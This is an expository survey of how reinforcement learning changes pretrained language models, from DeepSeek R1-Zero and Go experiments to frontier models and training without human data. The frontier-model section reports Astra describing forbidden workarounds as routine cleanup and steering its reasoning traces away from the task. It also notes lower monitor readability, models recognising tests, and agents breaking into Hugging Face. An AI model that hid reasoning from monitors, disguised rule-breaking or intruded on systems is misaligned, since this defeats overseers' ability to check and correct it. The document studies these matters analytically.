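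The training included a weak KL penalty, but Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps because they expected the model to move far from its original policy over thousands of steps. As in KLENT, the Go program that learned without search, the penalty slowed change without keeping the model close to its starting point.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The model may have seen some of the test questions during pretraining, because DeepSeek's filters could not exclude paraphrased versions. However, memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the follow-up model DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of the 2025 competition, whose questions were published after its training.

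R1-Zero's answers also became longer, growing from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and words associated with rethinking, such as "mistake", "check" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. Training did not directly reward rethinking. The model probably learned to do it because it led to more correct answers, much as AlphaGo Zero learned standard corner sequences because they led to more wins. However, the human text used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model already contained examples of people interrupting themselves and going back over their work.

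The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining text, which was mostly in those two languages. A reward for correctness does not discourage switching languages if the switch does not make the answer worse. Because credit is shared across the whole answer, training can also reinforce a switch that merely happened to occur in a successful one. The mixed text is hard for people to read, but it is still in human languages.

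To make DeepSeek-R1 more readable, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They tested the reward's effect on a smaller model with seven billion weights, not on R1-Zero. That model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance in mathematics was about the same and performance in coding was slightly worse. This small loss in one small model is weak evidence that human language limits reasoning in general.

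DeepSeek also trained DeepSeek-R1 to imitate reasoning that people had rewritten in a conversational style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". Guo and colleagues say R1's vivid style mainly reflects choices DeepSeek made and warn that it may lead users to trust the model too much. Because developers can restore a human style, how human a model sounds after reinforcement learning is a poor measure of how much of its human prior has survived.

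### Why reward favours nearby solutions

Many different policies can earn the same reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find the successful policy closest to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. This depends on training being on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 8% of its answers, solves it by geometry in 2%, and fails in the other 90%. If we throw away the failures and rescale the rest, we get a policy that uses algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this policy has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any policy that always succeeds: ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. A policy that always uses geometry also succeeds every time, but its divergence is ln(1/0.02), or 3.9. Supervised fine-tuning, in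 which a model imitates examples chosen by someone else, would lead to the geometry policy if all the examples used geometry.

The result extends to repeated training under idealised conditions, including a reward of either 0 or 1 and a mathematically convenient set of possible policies. Real networks may not meet these conditions. Ordinary gradient steps may also favour algebra by more than four to one, because the model samples algebra more often and training therefore reinforces it more often.

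The closest successful policy can still be far from the initial model. If the model initially succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the smallest possible divergence is 9.2. If only strange answers earn the reward, the closest successful policy gives strange answers. The theorem supports expecting human-like behaviour to survive reinforcement learning when several kinds of behaviour score equally well, but it does not support this when an unfamiliar strategy scores better, as move 37 did for AlphaGo.

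Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with three billion weights, which they trained to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools, and on a robot-control model, which they trained to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions, some by GRPO without a KL penalty and some by supervised fine-tuning. At the same level of skill on the new task, the GRPO versions had lost much less of their earlier ability than the fine-tuned versions, and their scores on a set of unrelated tests barely fell.

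Two differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning might explain this. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions.

| Method | Learns from its own current answers | Learns from wrong answers | Earlier abilities |
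|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Mostly kept |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | Yes | No | Mostly kept |
| SimPO (preferring good answers to bad ones from another model) | No | Yes | Lost more |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Lost more |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because the model trained on its own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and reports that supervised fine-tuning also causes much less forgetting if the model writes new examples for each pass through the data. Examples written only once, by the starting model, were not enough to achieve this reduction.

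Training by reward is not essential for limiting forgetting. In a toy task with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated exactly which fully correct policy was closest to the starting model. A network trained to imitate that policy forgot even less than one trained by reward. Across methods, KL divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models.

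All this evidence is about retained abilities, such as general knowledge and coding, in fairly small models. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds at the scale of the leading systems, and they didn't test whether a model keeps its dispositions or goals. DeepSeek's figures suggest that reinforcement learning can affect different parts of a model's behaviour differently. R1-Zero scored 88.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 87.1% for its base model, but its score for following formatting instructions fell from 58.6% to 46.6%.

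### How many weights change

Comparing a network's weights before and after training is another way to see what survives. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning left about 70% to 95% of the weights unchanged, including 86% in R1-Zero, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

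Retraining a model while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced nearly the same model. About as many weights stayed the same with a KL penalty (69.8%) as without one (68.8%). Whether the training answers resembled the model's own seemed to matter more. One model trained to imitate its own correct answers kept 91% of its weights unchanged, while some models that learned preferences from unfamiliar answers kept only about 7%.

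Later work attributes much of the reason that most of the pretrained network appears unchanged to rounding. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format with low precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000003, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction before the stored value changes.

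Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise format. The models performed identically, but training no longer left weights unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 30 billion weights. In the model's high-precision copy, only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same after a GRPO update. Training therefore changes nearly all the weights, most of them by very little.

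The contrast with supervised fine-tuning has held up better than the original percentages. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a stricter test designed for bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Part of that gap may come from step size. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable with large steps, so developers use small ones. DeepSeek used a step-size setting of 0.000003 for R1-Zero but started its supervised training at 0.00005, about 17 times as high. Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on published models, so they could not hold all such settings equal.

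Longer training changes more weights. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of weights left unchanged fell and then seemed to level off at around 80%. They note that R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and 86% of its weights were still unchanged, but they can't rule out that all these models would change far more with much longer training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the unchanged share fell during training, in models with one billion and four billion weights.

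Separate training runs seem to alter some of the same weights in different ways. Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed and found that about 60% of the weights altered in one run were also altered in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest that the pretrained model contains a part that reinforcement learning tends to use. Rounding could explain some of the overlap more simply, since a small weight needs only a small update to change its stored value in any run. *Sparsity Curse* compared the directions of the changes in separately trained models and found them almost unrelated. Training with reward may therefore produce different internal solutions even when it starts from the same human prior.

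The amount by which weights change is an unreliable guide to how much behaviour changes. The 14% of R1-Zero's weights that changed during reinforcement learning amount to about 94 billion, more than enough to support a very different policy. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and small changes sometimes did harm that larger ones did not.

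### Language models that learn Go

Go allows a closer comparison, because the task is the same as AlphaGo Zero's. Early reasoning models such as R1 were excellent at mathematics but very poor at Go. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, LoGos, to play Go and explain its moves in ordinary language.

Researchers sampled ten million positions from more than five million Go games by professionals and top amateurs, and had KataGo analyse them. They turned each analysis into a short text giving whose turn it is, several possible moves with likely continuations, and the best move. They then fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen2.5 model to imitate these texts, along with 100,000 Go commentaries and worked reasoning in mathematics and code.

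Reinforcement learning began only after that. LoGos wrote out its reasoning about a position, chose a move and estimated the chance of winning. If it chose KataGo's top-ranked move, the reward was between 0.9 and 1, depending on the accuracy of the estimate. Lower-ranked moves earned less, and a move outside KataGo's top ten earned 0.1. LoGos therefore learned to match a stronger player's choices and did not have to discover good moves by winning games.

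Ma and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 positions and counted a move as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates. This test is lenient, because a program that imitates human beginners scores 67.4%. One that imitates top amateurs and professionals scores 87.8%.

| What the model learned before reward | Score before reward | Score after reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go analyses and general reasoning | 60–70% | 88.1% and 88.6% |
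| Go moves without the analysis | Not reported | Below 50% |
| General instructions, no special Go data | 6.8% and 8.0% | Below 67.4% |
| Reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1, no special Go data | 0.6% and 4.7% | Lower than with general instructions |

(Where a cell has two scores, they belong to models with seven and 32 billion weights, though not always in that order.)

Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to professional players. It scored less than one percentage point higher than a program that imitates professionals, which is within the margin of error, and the score measures agreement with KataGo on single positions, not games won. Still, reinforcement learning raised the model from about beginner level to somewhere near that program's level, and only when the model had first been trained on Go analyses.

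Reward probably failed without them because the instruction-trained models lacked a usable representation of the board. They saw the game as a list of moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero received the board directly. To know where the stones are from such a list, a model has to track every placement and capture. Even LoGos became less accurate as games grew longer, until Ma and colleagues added a grid showing the current position. A shortage of good moves to reward doesn't fully explain the failure. A random legal move has roughly a 4% chance of being in KataGo's top ten, and the instruction-trained models started at 7% or 8%. At 7%, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one such move 69% of the time, so these models often had a success to learn from.

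The models without special Go data may also have needed far more training. They trained for about 1,000 steps, compared with 700,000 in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Their poor results show that general pretraining on human data didn't quickly make up for a lack of Go knowledge, but don't rule out that such models could play well with more training.

A model that went through the expert Go data twice started reinforcement learning at a higher level than one that went through it once, but finished at a lower one. Similarly, the early advantage that the Diplomacy program DNVI-NPU gained from human data shrank with further self-play. However, Ma and colleagues report only one comparison of the Go models, and the second pass may simply have made the model less likely to try different moves.

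The Go data is also only partly a human prior. The positions came from games between people, but KataGo, which had learned by self-play, chose and evaluated the recommended moves. LoGos uses human language to describe moves that were partly discovered without human examples. Ma and colleagues cite similar research on chess, in which language models learned from the play of specialised chess programs, written out in templates. Those studies concern imitation, so they give little evidence of what reward would add in chess.

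Strong amateurs also checked LoGos's explanations. They judged 218 of its 226 moves correct. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, they found 121 correct, 60 too vague to judge and 37 wrong. LoGos sometimes misused Go terms or made remarks that would fit almost any opening. It had learned to choose good moves more reliably than to explain them, as one might expect, since its reward scored the move and the estimated chance of winning but not the explanation.

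## What is observed in frontier models after heavy reinforcement learning

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and the companies that build them can afford far more reinforcement learning than most of the experiments in the last section used. If reinforcement learning weakens the prior a model learns from human data, the effect should appear first in these models. But the companies publish little about their training, and no public frontier model has a counterpart trained without pretraining. Observers can see only how a model behaves after both stages, so they have to guess which stage produced a given behavior.

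### How much computing power goes to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published figures for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours of chip time, about 4% of the 2.66 million hours used to pretrain its base model. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged 5,000 tokens, it wrote about 27 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, or 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion in its pretraining text. The two percentages differ mainly because chips work much less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time than when it processes existing text.

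In July 2025, xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. That ratio alone doesn't show what share of Grok 4's training computation was reinforcement learning. If pretraining stayed the same size, reinforcement learning would have grown from 1% of pretraining's computing power to 10%, or from 10% to an equal amount, depending on where Grok 3 started. A slide at the launch seemed to show equal amounts of both for Grok 4, but it was ambiguous and probably referred to chip time. If chips do a fifth as many calculations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, equal chip time would make reinforcement learning only a sixth of all the calculations.

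Reinforcement learning may have overtaken pretraining in Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Digital Applied's company blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed this. The post also claims that the same is now true of the leading laboratories, but one second-hand figure for a specialised model can't support that claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable public model, gives no computing figures for pretraining or reinforcement learning in its training section, and there seem to be none for the leading models from Anthropic or Google. Analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from post-training alone. If they are right, comparing those models would help show how reinforcement learning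 changes a fixed pretrained model, but the claim comes from outside OpenAI.

Small experiments suggest why the share of computing used for reinforcement learning might keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes tests that divided fixed computing budgets of different sizes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, it was better to use almost all of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning did little to improve a weak starting model. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

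Even the exact share of computing power used for reinforcement learning wouldn't show how far a model has moved from human text. A developer can use a lot of computing power on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from either.

### Changes in the written reasoning

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. A reward for correct answers does not directly constrain this text, so it is a natural place to look for drift away from human language. An early example was R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its traces.

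In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described odd vocabulary in the traces of OpenAI's model o3. The model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where their meaning is hard to work out, and called whoever might be checking its work "watchers". These are all English words, and a reader can guess what "watchers" means. For the other words, it is impossible to tell from the traces whether reward gave them a new meaning or they lost their meaning altogether.

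A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out from the first model's trace what that model did. In some tests, OpenAI adds a hint to a task and asks the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took or predict a property of its output, such as whether it cheated. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. If we multiply the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

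Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter traces that leave out the evidence the monitor needs, including more traces that are empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote longer traces, its score mostly recovered, except in two sets of tests. In those tests, OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace seemed unrelated to the change. In some coding tasks, Astra also described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to say that it was bypassing the constraint.

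Astra can also control what it writes in its traces. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their traces, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When Astra was asked a question about an American official and told to think about anything else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. OpenAI has found no sign that such text contains hidden reasoning, and when a task requires written reasoning, Astra does not seem able to conceal it.

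The fall in monitorability is a poor indicator of drift from human language. A reasoning trace can be hard to monitor without departing from ordinary English, because it may be blank, evasive or unrelated to the task.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more work between written tokens, so it may need to write less. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed were worried mainly about the precedent, and did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI would have to train a version of Astra without the loops to separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning.

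### Other reasons for strange text

Some of the odd language in reasoning traces may be compression. OpenAI shows three models' traces for the same physics question, with each model told to alternate capital and small letters. GPT-5.5's trace starts "We need answer multiple choice" and leaves out most articles and pronouns. Sol's starts the same way and then shrinks to a single line of symbols, while Astra's consists of readable sentences in alternating capitals. All three models answered correctly. Three traces written under an unusual instruction can't establish a trend, but they don't fit a simple pattern of each generation writing more strangely than the one before.

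People compress their language in the same way when they take notes. Models are also under pressure to be brief, because every token takes time and money to generate and a developer may penalise long answers. We can infer from such clipped text that a model is saving words, but we can infer little about whether it still thinks in human concepts.

Other strange passages may have no function. Like R1-Zero's switches between languages, a meaningless phrase can spread because it happened to appear in successful answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares training with and without written reasoning, and concludes that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning. Astra's wooden desk passage is an extreme case, since the model evidently didn't need it to answer the question.

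One could test this explanation by deleting the strange phrases from a trace and letting the model continue. If its accuracy stays the same, the phrases were probably leftovers. If its accuracy falls, the phrases were helping, though perhaps only by giving the network extra tokens to compute with, as any filler might.

A model can also pick up odd wording from other models. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained answers by OpenAI's models, and developers often train new models on the output of earlier ones. Odd words picked up this way should already be common when reinforcement learning starts, whereas words that spread because of reward should be rare at first and become more common during training. Developers can check this with saved copies of their models, which outsiders generally do not have.

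### What remains familiar

Traces from frontier models still contain a lot of information that other systems trained on human text can use. For both Astra and Sol, monitors given the trace did much better than monitors given only the model's actions. However, OpenAI used Sol itself as the monitor. Sol may be able to interpret phrasing that it shares with Astra but that would puzzle a person, so the result is weaker evidence that people can read the traces.

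Some of Astra's failings also resemble human ones. It uses euphemisms for forbidden workarounds, which OpenAI considers consistent with an increase in "motivated reasoning", the human habit of finding respectable reasons for what one already wanted to do. Astra may have learned euphemism from people, but the resemblance doesn't establish this. It could instead have learned from reward that describing a workaround openly scores worse, if its graders ever reacted to the wording.

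The assistant persona has also survived. Kokotajlo predicted that heavy training would gradually distort the original character, so a model with more reinforcement learning should behave less like it. In simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cautions that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This incident, like other rule-breaking, can be read either as the persona weakening or as the persona doing whatever it takes to finish a task.

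OpenAI also trains this persona deliberately. It says it improved Astra's behaviour at stages ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. If a persona survives such training, the reason may be the human prior or the rewards for behaving like a good assistant. To tell which, a developer would have to continue reinforcement learning on tasks alone, with no reward for character, and see whether the persona changed.

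### Whether mathematics has had its move 37

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that an AI-assisted proof in November 2026 might be the "Move 37" moment of mathematics, meaning that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the hardest of mental activities. Move 37 was also famous for being unfamiliar, which is what matters for the effect of a human prior. A proof can be beyond human ability without being unfamiliar.

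Mathematicians have examined an earlier result, on the unit distance problem, in more detail. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős got many such pairs from a square grid. If the grid's spacing is 1, a circle of radius √65 around any grid point passes through 16 others, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives every point far enough from the edge 16 partners one unit away. Larger grids allow more partners per point, but that number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

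In May 2026, an OpenAI model found an arrangement that does. With a later improvement by the mathematician Will Sawin, each doubling of the number of points gives roughly 1% more partners per point, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no program guiding its search for a proof.

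The points of Erdős's grid can stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, taking pieces of a fixed size from a sequence of ever richer systems. The more natural approach is to choose one richer system and take larger and larger pieces of it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues (2026), Sawin explains that this approach only gives Erdős's old result, whichever system one chooses, so people had no reason to think the choice mattered.

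The tools had been standard in number theory for decades. Arul Shankar, another contributor to the *Remarks*, calls the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious. Thomas Bloom describes the construction as a generalisation of Erdős's that is natural in hindsight but highly non-trivial. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and had considered the decisive idea of moving through richer systems, but he found it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails and gave up on it.

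Tim Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. This hint carries one bit of information if the expert thinks the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, and more if the expert, like almost everyone, believes it. For an expert who gives a counterexample a 5% chance, it carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Move 37, at 1 in 10,000, comes to about 13 bits on the same scale. Gowers guesses that the whole set of hints would be fairly short, though he admits that he is speculating wildly.

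The model stood out for the ideas it pursued. Shankar read its trace and reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, using many ideas from different fields, until it reached the crucial one and worked it out methodically. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and a very wide knowledge of techniques. The knowledge presumably came from pretraining. The patience might come from reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this.

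This resembles Schut and colleagues' finding that most of what was new and teachable in AlphaZero's chess was how the program applied familiar ideas. People could learn from this result too, and Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

The most important number for the comparison with move 37 is how likely OpenAI's pretrained model was to write the crucial step before any reinforcement learning, and no such figure is public. AlphaGo's developers could look up the probability that a network trained on human games gave to move 37, and OpenAI could make a similar calculation. A very low probability would suggest that reinforcement learning had taught the model to write a step it would otherwise hardly ever have written.

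Successful proofs are also a biased sample. Companies run their models on long lists of open problems and announce the ones they solve. Quanta Magazine reports that in one such attempt, a Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 Erdős problems. Known tools may have been enough for most of those nine, and the other 344 show little about whether a model could invent new tools.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In March, Terence Tao had said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous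 problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified it on 21 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

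The method seems to combine known mathematics in a new way, though little is known about it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that tool with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how long the series had to be. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

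These are first impressions of an argument that nobody yet fully understands. Claude's attempt to write it out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge warns that his summary of Claude's part might make no sense. According to Understanding AI, nobody can yet say whether the proof contains new ideas. Even a proof this long could consist entirely of familiar steps. AlphaGo chose move 37 without help, but Alpöge guided Claude through many attempts, so even a strange idea in the proof might be his.

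Mathematicians are checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shared parts of it months before Alpöge's announcement. If the proof is correct, they will be able to see how much its approach differs from the one Alpöge and Claude took.

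## Attempts to train general systems without human data

Some researchers want to build general systems that need much less human data than frontier models do, or none. So far, their results come from very small models, narrow tasks, or pretrained models.

### The case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for training general systems without human data. David Silver led the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think imitation can make a system competent at many tasks but probably not superhuman in fields such as mathematics and science. High-quality human data is running out, and it can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. An agent that learns from its own experience can keep producing useful data because it meets harder problems as it improves.

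In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton object to rewards based on human judgement. If an expert scores a cake recipe without baking it, the agent can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes would have worked. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it or how strong a new material was. They propose using a neural network to combine such measurements into one scalar reward that suits each user's goal, and using the user's feedback to correct the combination over time.

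Silver and Sutton expect such agents to stop reasoning in human terms. They doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for computation and point out that agents trained on human text also learn human mistakes. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and it would have needed evidence from the world to learn otherwise.

Their argument is stronger against human raters than against pretraining. A rater's opinion limits what can earn a reward throughout training, whereas pretraining sets only the starting weights. They write that agents trained in today's human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", but the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture seems to have gone beyond it.

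Silver and Sutton's main example, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, didn't start from scratch. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. Only one proof in a thousand was human, but the human proofs may have made the others possible, as human games did for AlphaStar's later training. Silver and Sutton want experience to outweigh human data, and a system can meet that goal even if its training begins with human data.

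Silver has a more radical plan for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes the method as "No pre-training. No imitation" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the six "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

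### Reward-based pretraining

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes replacing text prediction, the first stage of a language model's training, with training on rewards. It argues that predicting text teaches models to exploit surface patterns. Given "5+3=8; 2+1=3", a model can reduce its errors by learning that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Most human text also gives results without the reasoning behind them, just as a record of a Go game gives the moves without the reasons. A model rewarded for correct answers would have to produce the intermediate steps itself.

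Han and colleagues tested whether models can reason apart from what they have memorised by giving six of them simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, along with the full rules and worked examples. In one of the languages, which has only eight commands, OpenAI's o1 wrote a correct program to print a two-letter word 64% to 71% of the time, while the other five models never got above 13%. No model sorted a list of five items more than 1% of the time.

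The models tested were from 2024, and only o1 had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its lead suggests that reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar tasks. But o1 was also pretrained, so the test can't show whether it would have done better without pretraining.

Han and colleagues base that claim on an analogy with Go. They say AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo because imitation had trapped AlphaGo in a "local minimum", a way of playing that small changes can't improve even though better ways exist. But AlphaZero also had a better network, and AlphaGo Master escaped any such local minimum.

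They also ran their own comparison on a 9×9 Go board. One program learned from the games of 100 top players before reinforcement learning, and another used reinforcement learning from the start. They conclude that imitation can restrict later exploration, but their experiment included a KL penalty, which restricts exploration by design. Go on a small board also lacks the features that make language hard to learn from scratch.

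Han and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, since random writing would almost never earn a reward. They would therefore start with artificial tasks that use few symbols and gradually increase the number. The model would learn general habits of reasoning first and apply them to human language later. It would look up facts in a separate memory and see only a little text at a time, which would give it fewer accidental patterns to exploit. Once the model had learned to reason, human data would serve as a store of knowledge.

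### Self-play with zero data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried something close to that first stage in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained two networks from random weights. The generator writes computer programs, and the learner predicts their outputs. Each round has four steps.

1. The generator writes a batch of programs in a minimal language, much like the eight-command language in Han and colleagues' test. Its instructions move along a row of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), change them, repeat a loop, and read or output a byte.
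2. A universal Turing machine, which can in principle carry out any computation, runs the programs. Every string of instructions counts as a valid program, and the machine limits the length of the output.
3. The learner goes through each output and predicts the next byte at every point. It then adjusts its weights to predict better, as a language model does with text.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs that score well. It also practises on successful programs from earlier rounds and on slightly altered copies of them.

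The choice of reward is the difficult part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But a generator could then fill its outputs with random bytes, which are very hard to predict and teach the learner nothing. They decided to reward programs that extend what the learner is already learning:

r = |g · (P ⊙ d)|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's error on the program's output, which gives how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. The vector d is the learner's weights from halfway through the training so far, minus its current weights. P scales each entry of d by the step size that the training method currently uses for that weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

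For example, if a learner has two weights, P is 1 for both, and d is (0.3, 0.1), a program whose output has the gradient (2, 1) earns 0.7. If the learner already predicts an output almost perfectly, the gradient is tiny, say (0.02, 0.01), and the program earns 0.007. A program that outputs random bytes might produce a large gradient, such as (1, −3), but earn 0 because that gradient is unrelated to the learner's recent progress.

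The generator also has a KL penalty, which keeps it near a policy that picks symbols at random rather than one based on human data. With 19 symbols to choose from, each extra symbol makes a program 19 times less likely under that policy, so the penalty favours short programs.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and code, none of which it had trained on. Its error fell predictably as they used more computing power, C, following the curve

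L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computing can't remove. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about 25% of the error above the floor. Published results for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which works out at about 10% to 20%. This doesn't mean that self-play is a better way to learn English. It leaves a higher floor, because the learner never sees an English word during training.

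The learner improved much more slowly when Cowsik and colleagues drew programs from a fixed random distribution instead of the generator, even though that distribution covered every possible program. The generator had produced programs for geometric sequences by round 256 and for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. Random drawing produced neither in 164 million programs, and would be expected to need more than 53,000 rounds to produce one.

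A third kind of training data came from artificial grammars that people had designed to have the nested structure of language. Learners trained on this data did better than the self-play learner on text and code, but much worse on images, music and speech. Human knowledge about the structure of language therefore helped with language even though the training data contained no human-written sentences.

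The self-play learner could also learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. When the task was to add two numbers, it first answered with common bytes and then copied earlier ones. It got the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half after eight.

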